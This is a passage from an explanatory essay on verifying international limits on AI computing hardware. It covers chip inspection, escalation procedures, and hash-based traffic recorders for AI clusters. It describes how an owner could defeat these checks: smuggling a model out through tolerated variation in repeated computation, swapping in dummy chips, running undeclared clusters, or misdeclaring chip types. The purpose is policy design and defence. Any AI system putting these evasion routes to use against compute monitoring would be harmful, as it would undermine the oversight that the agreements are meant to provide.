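If a module fails the speed test twice, the inspectors should first seal it in place or keep it on camera so that nobody can swap it, and give both sides a copy of the results. Then they can move it to another slot, which shows whether the fault is in the module or the server. They should also use a check with a different root of trust, such as an infrared photograph. If the module still looks wrong, the owner gets a fixed number of days to explain it. Hardware fails often enough to justify this wait. At the rate Meta reported, a hall of 10,000 accelerators would have about five unexpected interruptions a day.

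If the explanation isn't good enough, Baker and colleagues recommend starting with requests for clarification. They note that studies of arms control have found permanent commissions of experts helpful for this. The next step is a focused investigation, with more sampling in the suspicious area. In this hall, that could mean checking every server from the same delivery, or every server that the same technician repaired. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility's whole inventory counted again, which is slow and costly. A further step would be to allow more intrusive methods than the agreement normally permits.

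In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, switching off this hall would cost about $480,000 a day. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a country can't build up a large violation from many small ones that nobody can prove. Partial penalties make sense as a deterrent, but they would sometimes punish an honest owner for unreliable hardware.

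Inspectors should not accuse the owner until a repeat test and an independent check have confirmed the anomaly and the owner's explanation has failed to account for it. Even then, if only one module among thousands is false, a dishonest supplier or a thief might be responsible and the owner might be a victim. A pattern across many modules is much harder to explain innocently.

### Recording the traffic instead

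Some researchers would rely much less on chip identity. *A system overview* treats any processor that the relying side did not make itself as untrusted, even after an inspection, because it is so hard to prove that a modern chip has no hidden function. It proposes checking what the cluster computed instead.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the device that would collect the evidence. It sits on the data links between a cluster and the outside world, computes hashes of the traffic, and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the traffic stays with the owner. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light in an optical fibre, lets the owner confirm that the inspector receives only hashes.

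Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a closed room inside the data center, and can't change the data without changing the hash. The owner, the inspector and a third party each have their own computers in the room, which repeat the recorded AI work and compare the results. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree. The inspector can use an accelerator she distrusts for the heavy arithmetic, as long as she doesn't give it the answer the owner claimed.

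This approach would work with existing accelerators, including ones whose keys or firmware nobody trusts. *A system overview* aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to deploy. Checking a sample of records also takes far less work than testing a sample of modules. By the same formula, 3,000 records without a mismatch give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of all records are false, however much the cluster computes. Computers could check those records automatically, whereas testing 3,000 randomly chosen modules would mean opening more than nine in ten of the hall's servers.

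Cankaya and colleagues say that this design still needs testing on real hardware. An owner could smuggle out data in the small variations that an inexact repeat of the work would tolerate. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to carry away a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days. Repeating the work bit for bit would largely prevent this leak, but the inspector would need to know the accelerator's model, because rounding differs between some accelerator models.

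Inspectors also need to know the type of chip to detect secret work. A recorder at the edge of a cluster doesn't prevent secret work inside it. It only makes the results hard to get out, and a short answer could still get through. To detect the work itself, the inspector has to compare the declared work with how much the chips in the hall could have done. That comparison would fail if chips declared as H20s were really H200s, which is also the false declaration that is hardest to catch by testing chips.

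The recorder might also fail to reveal a missing chip. A dummy sends no traffic, and the owner could declare its slot idle. The real chip could be running in a building with no recorder, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from their scope. The amount of undeclared computing could be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a named company.

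Inspectors would also have to guard the building, look for hidden links and authenticate the recorders, perhaps by taking some apart at random. How much chip authentication they still need depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a limit on how much computing power a country owns requires no evidence of what the chips compute. Inspectors would then mainly count and identify chips, and traffic records would add little. Traffic records are more direct evidence than chip checks if the agreement instead restricts which AI models a company may run.

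Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four include monitoring by devices outside the chip. They leave open whether such devices can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. Their last resort is to cut power to the whole facility. An inspector wouldn't need to know the model of a switched-off chip, but would still need to know that it isn't a dummy.
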